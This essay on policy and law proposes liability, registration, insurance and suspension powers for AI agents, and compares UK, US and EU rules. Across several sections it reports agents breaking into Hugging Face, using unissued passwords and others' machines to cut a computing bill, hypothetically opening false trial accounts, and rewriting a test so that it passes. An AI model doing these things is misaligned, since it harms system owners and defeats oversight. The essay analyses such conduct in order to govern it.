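An agent needs an equivalent of a van's no-user-in-charge operator, but people cannot follow everything that large groups of agents do. The agents in the July 2026 break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute.

The law could require the deployer to set the agent's permissions and spending limits and to be able to stop it. The supplier would have to look for patterns across all its customers, because it can see fifty strange logins where a single firm may see only one. A person would have to approve certain actions before the agent takes them, such as the first use of a password that the deployer had not issued.

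Those approvals would slow the agent down, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them. Monitoring by the supplier would also expose customers' confidential work, which a hospital or law firm might not accept.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Hiring a verifier would be too expensive for most suppliers of agents, but the requirement could work for the few companies whose models most agents use.

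### Suspending it

A regulator's power to suspend needs more gradations for agents than for vehicles. Suspending a fleet of vans takes those vans off the road, but suspending a widely used model could interrupt thousands of unrelated businesses, including some that people depend on for medical care or electricity.

Under another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies might have to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, block particular accounts or move essential services to an earlier version. The table compares the bill's emergency power with existing powers and others that legislators have proposed.

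| | When officials can act | What they can stop | How long it can last | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act, on suspicion | They suspect an infraction, a breach or a failure of the self-driving test | Use of the authorised vehicles | Until the enquiry ends, plus any time needed to take further action | Appeal |
| AI Kill Switch bill | They determine that a serious incident has occurred | The model, or particular users' access to it | No stated limit | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, or go to court within 60 days |
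| FRONTIER bill | They find an imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which they can renew on a fresh finding | Expedited hearing at which the government must justify the order, then court |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | They consider it necessary and appropriate | The model's availability on the EU market | No stated limit | Challenge in the EU courts |

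The best combination for agents would probably be a power to disable one capability for a short time on suspicion, and a power to stop the whole agent only after a written finding. In the computing-bill case, the regulator could block all copies of the agent from using passwords they had not been issued, while they continued their other work. Suppliers would have to build these controls in advance and keep an older version ready, though that version might have learned the same unintended goal.

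The AI Kill Switch bill also comes unusually close to regulating unintended goals directly. It defines a loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and sets no minimum level of harm. The computing-bill agent's case would count as a loss of control if its model had cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and the company offering the model earned at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, the definition would also cover a coding agent that rewrote a test to pass it. Companies would have to report each case within 15 days, and officials could receive far more reports than they could read.

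### Testing and published weights

The Automated Vehicles Act authorises vehicles for use on public roads. A similar law for agents might apply only once a company began offering them to customers, so it would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch bill has the same weakness. Its definition of a serious incident excludes structured testing, and it covers only companies that make the model available to others, but OpenAI never released the main model involved in the attack.

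The FRONTIER bill covers development and internal use. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing models. The simplest approach for a responsible-entity law is to start the duty to compensate when an agent first runs with tools, even if it has no customers. This would cover much harmless research, and companies might move tests abroad to avoid it. Exempting small experiments from registration, but not from the duty to compensate, would reduce the burden.

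Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can run copies that the developer cannot update or stop. The AI Kill Switch bill would apply to companies that offer a model as a hosted service, so a developer that only published the weights might fall outside it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise the definitions by rule, taking account of how developers make weights available.

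The natural choice of responsible entity is whoever runs the copy of the model. A business that does so can buy insurance, but a student running an agent at home may be unable to pay a £400,000 claim. The law could also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check that customers' agents have a responsible entity. Those companies would then have to inspect their customers' work, and the rule would not reach someone with enough machines of their own. The publisher could owe a single duty to test the model before release, since it cannot supervise every copy afterwards.

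### Insurance, guarantees and insolvency

Since nobody has to insure an AI agent, the new law would have to say where the money comes from.

Insurance is the obvious source of money for compensation, but agents are harder to insure than cars because many can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year that its agent causes a £400,000 loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing £4 million. If the failures are independent, claims should exceed 20, or £8 million, only once in several hundred years. But if all the firms use the same model and a bad update would affect every copy, the insurer might face a 1 percent chance each year of 1,000 claims at once, costing £400 million. The average yearly cost is still £4 million, but the insurer must be able to pay £400 million in a bad year rather than about £8 million.

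Some insurers are already becoming less willing to cover this kind of risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a law required insurance that nobody sold, suppliers would have to close. The government could share the largest losses, as the Treasury does for terrorism through the British reinsurer Pool Re, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk that developers create.

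A guarantee can replace or supplement insurance. A start-up might obtain one from its parent company, a bank or the model's developer. A bank guarantee is very reliable, but the bank will charge for it and may lend the start-up less as a result. A parent company's guarantee is cheap, but it is worth little if the same disaster also bankrupts the parent.

A supplier's contract might require the deployer to indemnify it against claims, which means covering the supplier's losses from them, or might cap what the supplier owes the deployer at a year's fees. If the firm in the computing-bill case paid £30,000 a year for its agent, such a cap would leave it with £370,000 of a £400,000 loss. These terms can sensibly divide a loss between businesses that understand the risk, but they should not reduce what the victim receives. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*), has a separate title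 on "unconscionable liability limitations". A British law could go further and forbid a large supplier from passing on losses that its customer could not prevent.

Indemnities and unsecured claims lose most of their value when a company becomes insolvent. Suppose the supplier fails and leaves £100,000 to share among ordinary creditors who are owed £2 million. The owner of the machines would receive 5 percent of its £400,000 claim, or £20,000. If the supplier had liability insurance, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 would let the owner claim directly from the insurer.

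Even then, the insurer could usually rely on the defences it had against the supplier, for example that the supplier had lied about its testing. A new law could prevent insurers from using most of these defences against victims, as the law on compulsory motor insurance does. Insurers would charge more, because they could not recover much from an insolvent supplier.

Another problem is that many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and an unintended goal may come to light after the supplier has closed. English solicitors' firms must have insurance that covers claims for six years after they close, and the law could require something similar of agent suppliers. Suppliers could also pay into a fund for victims who cannot identify the agent that harmed them, like the one the Motor Insurers' Bureau runs for people hit by untraced drivers. Careful suppliers would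 then help pay for harm caused by the agents of companies that never registered.

### A sample duty

The following draft combines these choices. The £5 million figure is illustrative, and a real statute would need definitions, exemptions and rights of appeal.

1. A company that supplies or tests an AI agent must register as its responsible entity before the agent first runs with tools that can act on a computer system. If no company supplies the finished agent, whoever runs it is the responsible entity.
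2. An agent commits an infraction if it:
   - uses an account, password or computer without permission from a person entitled to give it; or
   - does anything else that would be an offence if an individual did it.
3. In deciding whether an individual would have committed an offence, a court must assume that the individual knew whatever the agent retrieved or wrote during the task, and intended any result towards which its behaviour reliably steered.
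4. The responsible entity must compensate the owner of anything the agent used without permission, and anyone the agent deceived or injured, for loss that the infraction caused. This includes purely financial loss. No contract can reduce the victim's claim.
5. The responsible entity must be able to stop every copy of the agent that it runs, and must disable any ability that the regulator orders it to disable.
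6. The responsible entity must hold insurance or a guarantee of at least £5 million for each infraction, and must keep it for six years after it stops supplying the agent.

Clause 4 allows claims for pure economic loss but limits who can make them. If the agent's jobs slowed down the other company's machines, that company could claim, but its customers could not claim for business they lost as a result. The draft leaves those losses with the customers so that one infraction does not lead to an unlimited number of claims.

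### The computing bill under the draft

Suppose a start-up built the agent on a large developer's model and supplied it to the firm. The start-up is the responsible entity. When the company that owns the machines finds the firm's jobs running on them, the firm tells the company who supplied the agent.

The agent used a password and machines without permission, so it committed an infraction under the first part of clause 2. The owner does not have to prove that anyone was careless, that the agent was defective or that it was pursuing an unintended goal. The start-up's insurer pays the £400,000. A court could reduce this amount if the owner had carelessly left the password within reach.

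The insurer could then try to recover the money from the firm or the model's developer, as a van's insurer can after paying a cyclist.

Clause 3 matters when the agent uses a less obvious method. For example, it might lower the bill without using a stolen password, by opening 400 free trial accounts with a cloud provider, each under a slightly different company name. If it had opened the page stating the limit of one trial per company and then entered false names, the court would assume that an individual in its place knew the rule and intended to evade it. That would probably be fraud, so the agent would have committed an infraction and the provider could claim for the free computing. If the agent had never opened the page, the case would be much weaker, although the false company names would still be suspicious.

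The draft would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since clause 1 applies to tests. OpenAI would have been the responsible entity, and Hugging Face could have claimed its investigation costs despite the usual rule on pure economic loss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act already divides duties between companies. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

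A deployer has significant duties mainly when it uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it presents a serious risk. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. A deployer or other company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who retrains a general-purpose model as its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Many people who adapt open-weight models use less than that, so they do not become providers.

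In the computing-bill case, the Act would require very little of the firm, because cutting a computing bill is not on the list of high-risk uses. The model's provider would have its general duties, but a £400,000 loss would hardly count as a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the general duties since August 2026, but it cannot order the provider to compensate the owner of the machines.

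The Act is therefore stronger than the sample duty on documentation and testing, and much weaker on paying victims.

### The American access arrangement

The United States has moved towards government control over model releases without a statute establishing it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

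Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and reportedly received approval for a full launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June.

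The legal basis is weak. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require permits unless an existing or new law authorised it, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review says export-control law is a strained fit for withdrawing a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticises the government for acting after release and without agreed thresholds, which disrupted customers who had begun to rely on the models.

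The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to another.

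The arrangement gives officials a quick way to delay a dangerous model, which matters when a model can find security flaws that nobody has fixed. But it has no public register or published standard, and it provides nothing for victims. It also would not have covered the computing-bill agent unless its model was exceptionally good at hacking. A British drafter could learn from it that companies may treat a request as an order when the government has recently punished a competitor. Any informal power to ask for a delay should therefore come with published criteria and a right to go to court.

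Congress has considered more formal systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the government to test models above a set level of computing power before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the FRONTIER bill went to committee the same day. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

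### Whether ordinary liability law is enough

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general rules on harm, contract and crime, and that legal change should be rare, modest and general. Dickinson describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then regulate it. Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot know how the technology will develop, that large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies struggle to update those rules.

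The objection is strongest against authorisation. Any list of permitted actions that Parliament wrote in 2027 could look outdated by 2029, and the largest developers could afford the approval process much more easily than start-ups could. The secrecy of the American arrangement also supports Dickinson's worry about how officials use such powers.

The argument against legislating is weaker when applied to the duty to compensate. Under the rule on pure economic loss, the owner of the machines would probably receive nothing. Judges could change that rule, but only if someone with a suitable claim could afford to take it to the Supreme Court, and the change would also apply to careless builders and accountants. Parliament can make a narrower change. Judges also cannot create a register or make suppliers buy insurance.

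A statute can also leave the general law in place. The FRONTIER bill would stop states from adding certain new duties for AI developers, but it would preserve generally applicable laws. The sample duty could likewise leave victims free to sue for negligence if their losses exceeded the insurance or fell outside clause 4.

Parliament could reduce the risk of regulating too early by starting with registration, compensation and insurance, none of which requires predicting what agents will be able to do. Claims would then show which abilities cause enough harm to justify prior authorisation. But the regulator would learn about each danger after it had harmed people, so agents with hacking tools or control over power stations should need authorisation from the start.
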